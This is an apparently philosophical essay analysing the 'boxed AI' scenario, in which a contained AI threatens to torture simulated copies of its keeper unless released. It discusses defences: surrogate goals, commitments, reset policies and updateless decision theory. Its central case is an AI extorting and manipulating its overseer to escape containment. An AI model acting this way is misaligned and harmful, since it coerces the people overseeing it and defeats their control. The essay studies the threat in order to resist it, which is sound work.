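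Bostrom and Shulman give Dave a better reply when they argue that beings with the same moral status don't always deserve the same treatment. Many moral theories allow parents to put their own children before strangers, and Dave may owe more to the people he works for than to anyone inside the computer, particularly if his job is to protect those people. Bostrom and Shulman also think the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them.

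These are reasons to give simulated people less weight in some decisions, perhaps much less. But a mother who puts her own child first doesn't think the torture of a thousand other children counts for nothing. Only a weight of zero blocks the AI's threat no matter how many copies it makes, and these examples don't support a weight of zero.

Emulated people who live among us would be a further difficulty. Suppose a friend of Dave's has died, but a computer runs an emulation of her brain and she goes about town in a robot body. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive this way, much as people survive a coma. If Dave values only base reality, he has to decide whether she is part of it. If she isn't, because her mind runs on a computer, he must stop caring about a friend he sees every day. If she is, because the street she walks down is real, then her pain stops counting whenever she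 disconnects the robot and spends the evening in a simulated garden, even though the same computer is still running the same mind.

### Does the hundredth copy count as much as the first?

Dave could accept that simulated people matter but deny that 999 identical copies matter 999 times as much as one. Wei Dai's thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* supports this view.

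You learn that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. They all started from the same data and run the same deterministic program, so they never diverge. The organisation that runs them has almost no money left, and you must choose what it does. Under option A, it shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one going until the end of the universe. Under option B, it bets its remaining money, with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

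Both options leave one copy running on average, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent between them. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He calls the intuition behind this *identical copy immortality*. As long as one copy of him lives on, losing the others doesn't seem to matter much.

One commenter thought ordinary risk aversion would explain the preference. But another pointed out that people are usually cautious with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. For this to explain the choice of A, the first copy would have to be worth more than the hundredth, which is what Dai was suggesting.

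Another objection is that our intuitions evolved when nobody could copy people, so we shouldn't trust them here. The commenter who raised this asks us to suppose that somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running, which makes it seem more reasonable not to mind whether the organisation chooses A or B. But Dai's intuition implies the same here, because if 50 copies are safe, it hardly matters what happens to the other 100.

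Dai himself sees a more serious problem. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, we have copies in other branches, and on some philosophical views we also have copies in other possible worlds. Identical copy immortality seems to imply that we shouldn't much mind dying here as long as those copies survive. Most people would mind, and Dai has no theory of why the intuition holds in some cases but not in these.

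His choice is also about survival, and what holds for survival may not hold for pain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. A commenter on Dai's post quotes Bostrom as saying it is implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere. The commenter disagrees and regards two synchronised copies as one individual in two places.

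It may help to make Dai's example about pain. Suppose an AI is torturing 100 identical copies. You can free 99 for certain, or gamble on a 99% chance of freeing all 100 and a 1% chance of freeing none. On average, one copy goes on suffering either way. If extra copies count for almost nothing, you should gamble, because freeing 99 and leaving one in torture achieves almost nothing. I expect fewer people to accept that than to share Dai's preference for A.

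Even if Dai's intuition extends to pain, it doesn't let Dave ignore simulations altogether. If all 999 copies refuse and suffer in exactly the same way, they count as roughly one tortured person. That would defeat the hostage threat in the model, since refusing would lose 10 instead of 9,990, while releasing the AI would lose 5,000. But the AI could get around this by torturing each copy a little differently, so that each would count separately.

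Whether the intuition helps against the identity threat depends on what explains it. One possible explanation is that identical brains produce separate streams of experience, but a second stream adds less value than the first. Dave is then still 99.9% likely to be a copy, and if he is afraid for himself, it won't comfort him that his pain adds little to the total. Another possible explanation is that identical brains share a single stream. Then it is unclear whether he can work out his chance of being tortured by counting copies, and the AI's argument is much weaker.

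### Clones and kidnapped people

If it matters that the AI's victims are simulated, replacing them with flesh-and-blood people should change what the keeper ought to do. Commenters tried this substitution in a story where aliens torture simulated people to make humanity surrender. In one version, the aliens kidnap 90% of humanity and demand that the other 10% kill themselves. Someone objected that losing so many people would wreck the world's governments and economies, which would make it a different problem. To avoid that disruption, another version has the aliens grow clones from human DNA and torture them away from Earth.

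The same change works for the boxed AI. Suppose the AI has an accomplice who holds 999 clones in a warehouse and will inflict a loss of 10 on each of them unless the keeper releases the AI. The keeper knows who he is, so this is purely a hostage threat. Base reality loses 9,990 if he refuses and 5,000 if he releases the AI, so a keeper who values only base reality should release the AI.

An identity threat can also use clones. The accomplice could give each clone the keeper's memories and put him in a replica of the room, with a lever that isn't connected to anything. Elga's story already works this way, since Dup doesn't have to be simulated. The keeper is again 99.9% likely to be one of the victims, but the victims are now in base reality. His expected loss is 9.99 if he refuses and 5 if he releases the AI, the same as for the keeper who counts everyone, so domain restriction no longer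 protects him.

If the AI kidnaps ordinary people, it can make only the hostage threat, because a man locked in a warehouse knows he isn't standing at the terminal. Otherwise the threat has the same form in every version. It would be strange if the keeper ought to open the box for clones but not for software that would suffer just as much. Someone who thinks the keeper should refuse in both cases needs a reason that has nothing to do with simulations.

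Simulation does make people easier to create. One commenter describes the boxed AI's threat as a hostage situation in which the terrorist has a factory for making more hostages and the negotiator has no SWAT team. Growing and housing a million clones would be slow and expensive, whereas an AI with enough computing power could make a million copies quickly. Perhaps the keeper should therefore disregard people who are easy to make, rather than people who are simulated. But then a clone's life would lose value as cloning technology improved, which is no easier to defend.

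In a milder example without torture, aliens from Ganymede are about to trade us niobium for cobalt when they reveal that billions of cloned humans work in their asteroid mines. The clones are already well treated, but the aliens will also give them ice cream if we send the cobalt for free. The commenter who invented this example thinks the real mistake, here and in the torture cases, is to care about other minds simply because they exist and have experiences like ours.

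### Is it foolish to care about what others can cheaply harm?

A more careful form of this argument is that some preferences are risky to have. If other people can thwart a preference of yours with very little effort, they can use it to extort you. One commenter illustrates this with an agent who can't bear the existence of heaps containing a non-prime number of pebbles. Aliens could build huge numbers of such heaps on their own planet, send him pictures and demand payment to stop. On this argument, it is stupid to care about heaps of pebbles, and stupid to care about simulated people for the same reason.

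A keeper who cares about simulated people is easier to extort than one who doesn't, but the same is true of anything else he cares about. If aliens threatened to exterminate the population of China, the threat would be a problem only for those who cared about the Chinese. One commenter says that a rock has no problems because it doesn't care about anything.

Defenders of the argument could try to distinguish China from the simulations. You can travel to China and back, so what happens there might affect you, whereas what happens in an alien's computer never will. Another commenter replies by imagining a paralysed man with two weeks to live. If he presses a button, he gets a dollar now, and a billion people in China die horribly after his death, so what happens to them can never affect him. If the only reason to care about distant people is that they might affect you, he should press the button.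 The commenter says most people would call this selfish rather than sane.

A keeper who gives in to the AI does not have inconsistent preferences. He prefers release to the torture of 999 people, and he gets what he prefers. Some people say that anyone who gives simulations moral weight is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, which would be a sign of inconsistency. The keeper does end up worse off than if nobody had threatened him, but so does anyone who hands his wallet to a mugger, and that doesn't make his preferences inconsistent.

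The argument gives the keeper a reason to wish that he didn't care about his copies, or at least that the AI believed he didn't. But it isn't evidence that the copies' suffering is unimportant. Children matter even though having them makes people easier to blackmail.

It also assumes that a keeper who cares about the hostages has to give in. One commenter asks why we should blame his concern for faraway strangers when we could equally blame the decision procedure that tells him to give in. Someone can refuse to pay a ransom and still care very much about the hostage.

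## Does it help to change your values or commit yourself before the threat comes?

A keeper who sees the threat coming might try to stop caring about simulations, or he might keep his values and bind himself to refuse. Because he does this before the AI copies him, every copy will inherit the result.

### General Thud and Fred

In a short story posted on an online forum, General Thud's assistant Fred wakes him with news of an alien invasion. The aliens are 2,376 small black spheres, so flimsy that one crumbles in Thud's hand. But some years earlier a few people copied their brains into a computer and posted the data on the internet, and the aliens have picked it up with radio telescopes. They are torturing a trillion simulated copies of these people and will continue until humanity marches all its citizens into death camps. Fred argues that humanity should surrender, because it has only ten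 billion citizens and the torture is much worse than death, but Thud fires him and goes back to sleep.

Fred ends up cooking in a cafeteria and having nightmares about the people in the spheres. He tells his analyst, Michael, that he can't find anything inconsistent in Thud's position. He admits that he never chose to care about simulations, but just started to as he grew up. Michael suggests that he could change again, and Fred says he doesn't want to. But he would prefer aliens not to have this much power over him, so Michael hands him a written procedure for changing his preferences. The story ends before Fred decides whether to use it.

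Fred's reluctance makes sense because he has to decide by his current values, and by those values the torture of a trillion people is terrible. If he follows the procedure, the torture continues and he stops minding. One commenter argues that if Fred wants his future preferences satisfied, he might as well learn to prefer the universe exactly as it is, and if he wants his current ones satisfied, he probably shouldn't change them.

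The procedure looks better if he uses it before any aliens arrive, because it might stop them from making the threat. Consider a keeper who counts everyone and may have to face an AI with 999 copies of him. If he keeps his values and the AI threatens him, he releases it, and base reality loses 5,000. If he has stopped caring, he and his copies all refuse, and the copies lose 999 × 10 = 9,990 by the values he has today. Let *t* be the chance of a threat if he keeps his values and *t*′ the chance if he changes them. By his present values, the change is worthwhile only if

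9,990*t*′ < 5,000*t*,

so it must cut the chance of a threat by about half. If the AI could run twice as many copies, it would have to cut the chance by about three quarters.

Another commenter doubts that the change would prevent the threat. The aliens will think there is a small chance that Fred hasn't really changed, and they lose nothing by trying. If the boxed AI reasons the same way, *t*′ equals *t*, and the keeper has made things worse by the standards he had when he chose. The commenter thinks that people who do care about simulated torture should go to war with extortionists instead of ignoring them. The aim would be to have no extortionists, so this policy makes sense only against those who can be deterred.

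### Giving the threat a harmless target

An agent could start caring about something new rather than stop caring about something old. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can therefore extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V makes her care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she stays alive.

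Baumann calls this a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the goal. Platinum spheres of that size rarely turn up by themselves, so Alice's dread of them won't interfere with the rest of her life. If she had chosen "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would have threatened both that goal and her original goal of staying alive. It may also help if Alice considers larger spheres worse, since Bob can then strengthen his threat by threatening a larger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

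Bob also has to believe that she has changed. Once she dreads the sphere, she has a good reason to keep her dread secret, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. Baumann adds that advanced AI systems might be able to check each other's goals by running faithful simulations.

Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive to Bob as before. If Alice made herself harder to extort, Bob might punish her to discourage this, and he would target something she cared about before the change. Domain restriction carries this risk because it makes a threat of simulated torture worthless. Baumann doesn't rule out defences that threateners dislike, but he suggests setting up a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment targets that goal.

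Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea and thought it would fail because the new values are unstable. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to deflect threats onto something other than the spheres, or to remove the dread. Baumann answers that she could also care about keeping her new values. Michael's procedure would raise the opposite problem for Fred, whose old values give him a reason not to make the change.

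A keeper could try this against the boxed AI by learning to dread its computing a certain long, meaningless number slightly more than he dreads the torture of his copies. The AI would then do better to threaten to compute the number, and nobody would suffer if he refused. But if the threat of torture would have made him open the box, the threat of the number will too. That would be a disaster, whereas Alice can live with losing some money. A surrogate goal would help the keeper only if he was going to refuse anyway, when it would save his copies from a combined loss of 9,990.

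### Changing the payoffs without changing the game

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to *safe Pareto improvements*. A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that achieves this regardless of how they would otherwise have bargained, so they can agree to it without first agreeing on who would have won.

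*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. In this game, each player either dares or swerves, and both do badly if both dare. The table gives the payoffs to player 1 and player 2 before and after they make an agreement.

| What they choose | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
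| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, which lowers none of the payoffs and raises most of them. Rescaling payoffs like this doesn't change which choice is best, so both players should choose as they would have without the agreement.

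The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would never take by herself. She can concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and leaves her with 0. Swerving is always better for her than that. But the players can agree to write their choices on paper first and then act on them in a prearranged way. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3, which gives them 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they let a random device decide, with a 5 in 12 chance that they really do both dare and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve. Each then expects

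(5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried their methods on randomly generated games and found safe Pareto improvements considerably more often than earlier methods, especially when the players could pay each other.

In another example, the harmless target is a simulation. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), suggests that two AIs could bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail they will simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. An agent that valued only base reality would call this harmless whatever happened in the simulation, but anyone else would want to know whether the simulated soldiers could suffer.

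### Surrogate goals in language models

Until recently, surrogate goals existed only in theory. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give them to language models. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on the rumours. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it gave in to the threat to spread rumours before it had the goal.

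The researchers compared several methods. They explained surrogate goals in the model's instructions, or fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour. They also tried splitting the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites that threat as the ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version. Because the last conversation doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model can't refuse on the grounds that burning money would hurt nobody.

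Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to completely pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions to stop this. They suggest that the models had learned from text in which people seldom make a threat without some reason to think it will work.

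These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They show that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, but not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and aim at it, because no threatener in the experiment had to choose between the targets. Baumann raises a related problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*: neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the other would find a threat against each goal.

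### Always pressing reset

The keeper can also leave his values unchanged and commit to refusing. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong's scenario that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never be in one.

He argued that an AI that knows him well enough to copy him also knows that he will press reset, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat or carrying it out. He wasn't claiming that he could shut the AI down before it hurt anybody, since, as Wei Dai had pointed out, it might have run the simulations already.

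It matters that he resets the AI and doesn't just say no. Suppose the AI values being free at 100, staying in its box at 1 and being reset at 0, and let *e* be the chance that the keeper gives in after all. If he responds to threats only by refusing, making one is worth

100*e* + (1 − *e*)

to the AI. That is more than 1 whenever *e* is above zero, so the AI might as well try. If he resets it, making a threat is worth only 100*e*, and the AI should keep quiet as long as *e* is below 1%. For the same reason, Thud's yawn wouldn't deter aliens who thought he might be bluffing.

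A keeper who breaks his word one time in fifty therefore won't deter this AI. Even a keeper who never breaks his word won't deter it if it expects its builders to switch it off anyway, because it then loses nothing by being reset. In Armstrong's story, the AI makes the threat just as Dave is leaving, when it has least to lose.

If the threat comes despite the commitment, the keeper has to decide whether to keep his word. If he counts everyone, or fears for himself, his expected losses are still 9.99 for refusing and 5 for releasing the AI, the same as if he had never committed himself.

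He may also no longer be the person who made the commitment. When he made it, there were no copies, so he could be sure that he was the original. If he was selfish, he lost nothing by promising that any future copies would refuse. But the man who hears the threat remembers making that promise and is 99.9% likely to be one of those copies, so he has a strong selfish reason to break it.

The keeper therefore needs a constraint that still binds him if he abandons his resolution. His employers could remove the release lever, or require the agreement of a second person who never talks to the AI. A faithful copy of the room would have the same safeguard, so a simulated keeper couldn't release the AI on his own either, and the AI would gain nothing by frightening the keeper or his copies.

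The AI could also simulate people very like the keeper who don't press reset. If he is certain that he will press it, he can be certain that he isn't one of them, so they give him no new reason to fear for himself, though the AI could still use them as hostages. It could also practise on them, trying thousands of messages until one made people like him open the box. A commitment to press reset "in situations like this" is useless against a message that he doesn't recognise as a threat.

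### Why check the other side's commitment?

The AI can make commitments too. Once the keeper has refused, the AI gains nothing from torture, so he may expect it not to bother. But if it has already bound itself to torture everyone who refuses, it will do so anyway.

The AI would have to convince the keeper of that. It could offer a proof from its own code, but a commenter under Armstrong's post doubts that most people could follow such a proof, or be sure that it had no flaw too subtle for them to see. The keeper could also refuse to look. Another reader suggests committing to run away screaming whenever anyone offers evidence that they can simulate you.

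The commenter then realised that the problem applied to AIs as well as humans, and asked why anybody would do the work of verifying an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. Somebody answered that the AI might have committed itself to carry out the threat against people who refuse to inspect its code. The commenter agreed that he would inspect the code if he believed this, but asked how he would have come to believe it rather than the opposite before looking.

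This puzzle seems to be a bigger problem for the AI's threat than for the keeper's commitment. The keeper can ignore a proof, but an AI that wants accurate copies of him has to study him, and it can hardly do that without learning that he presses reset. To stay ignorant of this, it would have to commit itself before making the copies.

Another commenter thought a blackmailer should also commit in advance. If the AI has committed itself to threaten people regardless of their commitments, the keeper's resolve to refuse no longer deters it, and both sides lose. The advantage seems to go to whoever commits first, or makes the commitment known first. By this reasoning, anyone who might want to blackmail people should announce now that he will ignore any commitment to refuse.

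Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, named this kind of situation a *commitment race*. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out. They could try to avoid this by promising to back down if the other had already committed. But each might worry that the other would see this promise and exploit it by demanding more, so each might prefer an unconditional commitment.

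If the keeper and the AI both do this, it tortures the copies and he resets it. The keeper does have a head start, since his employers can fix the rules before they switch the AI on. But that helps only if the AI takes notice of rules that came first. (An updateless agent refuses without having committed itself beforehand, so it may not need the head start.)

Safe Pareto improvements could make these collisions less harmful, but DiGiovanni worries that AIs will make hasty commitments that rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models will make commitments of this kind, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

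### Rewarding the copies who refuse

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a commitment that would change the keeper's odds without requiring unusual willpower. The keeper promises that if humanity builds a superintelligence that does what people want, he will ask it to use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him at the moment of the threat. Each copy who refuses to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The boxed AI has only the computing power in its box, so it can punish far fewer copies. A keeper who hears the threat should then think that he is probably in a friendly simulation and that refusing will get him a party.

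Suppose the AI runs 999 copies, with the same losses as before. The keeper's side will run M more copies and give each one who refuses a gain of 1, so a blissful life is only a tenth as good as the torture is bad. Nothing happens to a friendly copy who releases the AI. Adding up all M + 1,000 positions, refusing comes to

M × 1 − 999 × 10 = M − 9,990,

and releasing the AI comes to −5,000. Refusing is better if M is above 4,990. With a million friendly copies, the keeper has about a 0.1% chance of being one of the AI's copies, and he can expect to gain about 0.99 by refusing.

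This assumes that he is sure the friendly copies will exist. Suppose he gives that a credence of only 10%, because humanity may never build such a superintelligence or may not keep his promise. If he doesn't use the self-indication assumption, the number of copies can no longer save him. He has a 90% credence in a world where only the AI makes copies, so even with an unlimited number of friendly ones, refusing has an expected loss of

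0.9 × 9.99 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 8.9,

while releasing the AI has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. To make him refuse, the reward would have to be worth about 45 to each copy instead of 1. If he does use the assumption, he can make up for the doubt with larger numbers, and about 50,000 copies will be enough.

The promise also depends on what the original does, because if he releases a hostile superintelligence, it would probably stop anybody from keeping the promise. A keeper who is sure he will refuse can expect the friendly copies to exist, and so can think he is probably one of them, but a keeper who is sure he will give in should expect none. So the promise helps most when the keeper was already inclined to refuse.

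The scheme does nothing for someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The reader who proposed it advises such people to give up that view by exposing themselves to pleasurable experiences, which amounts to changing their values after all.

This is the kind of brain race that made Elga uneasy. A referee objected that if Dr. Evil trusts his memory of creating the brains, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga answered as he had about Dr. Evil's childhood memories, and the keeper can answer the same way about his promise. Even if the keeper is a copy in the AI's box, his memory of making the promise is a record of what the original did, provided that the AI copied him accurately.

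The keeper would run his defensive simulations with the resources of a galaxy he doesn't have yet, so they give him less of an advantage over the boxed AI than they seem to. The AI can also promise to run its own simulations if it ever gets out by some other route, and a commenter adds that other unfriendly AIs might run them on its behalf. If Armstrong's AI raises its total to five million copies, the keeper needs about 50 million at the original reward, and each side can go on promising more. How many of these copies he should expect to exist then depends on how likely he thinks each side is to control the galaxy.

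## When would an updateless agent refuse?

A keeper who resolves to refuse may find, once the AI threatens him, that he no longer has a reason to follow through. An agent who follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this problem by doing what he would have wanted to commit himself to beforehand, even if he never thought of making a commitment. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a closely related theory. On either theory, a keeper who cares about every copy as much as about himself can still refuse, but only if refusing makes the AI unlikely enough to make the threat.

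### One decision in a thousand places

Suppose a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason in exactly the same way.

A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting gains her another $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) thinks of her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results. Since her twin is computing the same function, they will both cooperate or both defect, so she cooperates and they get $1,000,000 each.

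Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other to display 7,336, but if both work properly, they will display the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of connection *subjunctive dependence*. It also holds between an agent and a predictor who has an accurate model of her.

A mere correlation between an act and a bad outcome isn't enough to make an updateless agent refuse. Suppose a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers would get cancer more often, but the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's decision. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking would therefore smoke.

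In the model of the thousand keepers, the original and his 999 copies all compute the same function from the same evidence, so the keeper is in effect choosing for all of them. That alone doesn't justify refusing. Once the AI has made its threat, 999 tortures would lose 9,990 and one release would lose 5,000, so he should still release the AI.

### Choosing as if you had not seen the threat

The agent refuses only because he also sets aside what he has just learned. The clearest example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see the million take both boxes, since they already know what is inside. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who would take both hardly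 ever see the million. An FDT agent would leave the $1,000, so he nearly always finds the million.

This seems strange, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a more familiar case has the same structure. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you get there. Many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem think you should pay the driver, even though you are already safe by then.

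An updateless agent considers every *policy*, a rule that gives an act for each thing he might observe. He works out the expected utility of each policy from the probabilities he had before he observed anything. He then picks the best policy and does what it prescribes for his situation.

The second step matters most. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing between policies isn't enough if the agent has already updated on what he sees. An agent who first took the full box for granted would still choose a policy of taking everything. The paper treats FDT as combining updatelessness with an unusual notion of causality. This fits the keeper's case well, because the causality links his choice to his copies' choices, and updatelessness lets him count the threats that his policy prevents.

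Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When the blackmail letter arrives, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them.

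Fiona, the FDT agent in the paper, refuses. If her policy is to pay, the blackmailer runs the program and Fiona loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she never gets a letter.

Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly runs the program against 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then has an expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is less than $1,000. Fiona refuses even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

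*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and adds that it works better when the other side predicts more accurately. It also works even if the prediction has already been made, whereas a causal decision theorist can gain by committing herself only before the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who works from an agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist facing this predictor would see no point in any commitment she could make during her life.

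### How much must refusing deter?

Suppose the AI threatens a keeper whose policy is to release it with probability *a*, and a keeper whose policy is to refuse with probability *b*. Every copy counts as much as the original. A policy of releasing the AI has an expected loss of 5,000*a*, and a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 9,990*b*. Refusing is better if

9,990*b* < 5,000*a*,

which means that *b*/*a* must be below about 0.5. Someone deciding in advance whether to stop caring about simulations faces the same inequality, but the updateless keeper can apply it after the threat has come, and he doesn't have to change his values.

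If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, releasing the AI has an expected loss of 4,500 and refusing has one of 999, so he refuses. If *b* is also 0.9, the expected loss from refusing rises to 8,991, so he releases the AI. He thinks the copies' pain is equally bad in both cases. His choice changes because refusing prevents most of the threats in the first case and none in the second.

The same reasoning applies if the victims are the 999 clones in the warehouse, where domain restriction gives the keeper no reason to refuse.

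A commenter on the story of General Thud and Fred thinks the argument about "caring about simulations" is "a false dilemma", and that the decision should depend on how much surrendering or refusing changes the chance that the aliens would have made their demand. The commenter compares the argument to deciding whether to cross a road by checking if the minute is a prime number instead of looking at the traffic lights. The story omits what the aliens would have done to a planet that never surrenders, so it doesn't contain enough information for an answer, and Armstrong's story has the same gap.

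Whether the keeper should refuse depends on how accurate the AI's predictions are and how many copies there are. Suppose the AI threatens only keepers it expects to give in, and is wrong about a fraction *e* of those who would give in and the same fraction of those who would refuse. Then *a* is 1 − *e* and *b* is *e*, and with 999 copies the keeper should refuse if *e* is below about a third. With N copies, the condition is *b*/*a* < 500/N. Against a million copies, he should refuse only if the AI's predictions are right at least 99.95% of the time.

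So the AI can overcome an updateless keeper by making more copies, as long as it doesn't also become better at predicting him. That may be difficult, because an AI that can copy the keeper can also predict him, as Yudkowsky argued about the reset button.

### Threats and trades

An agent who refused every conditional demand could never buy anything, so he needs a way to tell threats from trades. One reader of Armstrong's post thought the agent should obviously ignore blackmail and accept offers that benefit both sides, but didn't know how to derive this rule.

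The simplest suggestion is that a trade offers you something good, while extortion offers to spare you something bad. Another commenter shows why this fails with an example of two noisy neighbours. One loves loud music and, when you complain, offers to turn it down for ten dollars. The other plays loud music only so that people will pay him to stop, and he also asks for ten dollars. In both cases, you can put up with the noise or pay ten dollars for silence, but most people would call only the second neighbour an extortionist.

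The two neighbours differ in what they would do if they couldn't make you an offer. The music lover would play his music anyway, so his offer leaves you no worse off. The extortionist would have no reason to play any, so you would be better off if such deals were impossible.

The same test applies to the boxed AI. If it would never have made any copies without a keeper to frighten, it is making a threat. If it was already torturing simulated people because it enjoys doing so, and it offers to stop in return for its freedom, it is proposing a trade. A policy of refusing would not have prevented that torture, and with the numbers in our model, the keeper should accept. But classifying the AI may require looking far into its past because, as one commenter noted, it could have decided a billion years ago to start enjoying torture in order to have something better to bargain with.

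"Would have done anyway" is also hard to define exactly. One proposal is to compare the offer with an outcome in which neither side tries to influence the other. Another commenter saw no reason to single out that outcome. In a formal decision problem, doing nothing is just one more option, although people tend to think of it as the default. If you could make 1,000 paperclips, an offer to make 100 for a paperclip maximiser could equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer.

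On this baseline, an agent who cares about people is unusually easy to threaten, because you can make the world worse by its standards just by creating a person on your own computer and torturing her. By contrast, making a paperclip and then melting it leaves a paperclip maximiser no worse off.

An updateless agent doesn't need the labels if he knows *a* and *b*. The extortionist plays music because people pay him, so a policy of refusing reduces his noise, but it has no effect on the music lover's. "Threat" is a convenient label for cases where *b* is well below *a*, but it is least useful when that is in doubt.

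### AIs that threaten refusers anyway

Some AIs will threaten a keeper who would refuse. An AI may have mistaken him for someone who would give in, or thought the chance that he would was high enough to make a threat worth trying. The calculation already includes these mistakes as part of *b*. Refusing does not help the copies of him that this AI is about to torture, but it is still the best policy if such mistakes are rare.

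If an AI has committed itself to threatening every keeper, whatever his policy, then *a* and *b* are equal and the keeper should give in. But he may not know which kind of AI he will meet. Suppose a fraction *f* of the AIs he might face have made this commitment, and the rest predict a keeper's policy perfectly and threaten only those who would release them. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is *f*, so he should refuse them all if *f* is less than about a half.

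He could try to do better by giving in only to the committed AIs. This would be the best policy if their number were fixed and he could recognise them. But it gives every other AI a reason to commit itself too, or to look as if it had, and if all of them can do that, he ends up releasing them all. Whether he should make the exception depends on how many AIs would commit themselves because of it, which is the problem of commitment races from the last section.

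### Would you refuse to pay a dollar?

The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

Schwarz asks you to suppose that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1, once. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He thinks this is insane, because the blackmailer has already approached you and you can't choose not to be blackmailed. He stipulates that she is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers.

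The example is slightly less damaging than it looks, because an FDT agent wouldn't always refuse. If ruin means losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer mistakenly approaches one refuser in ten thousand, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $100, so Fiona pays the dollar. She refuses only if the error rate is below one in a million. If she is blackmailed anyway, she then loses $1,000,000 to save $1. Schwarz admits that he can't prove she is wrong from premises that both sides accept.

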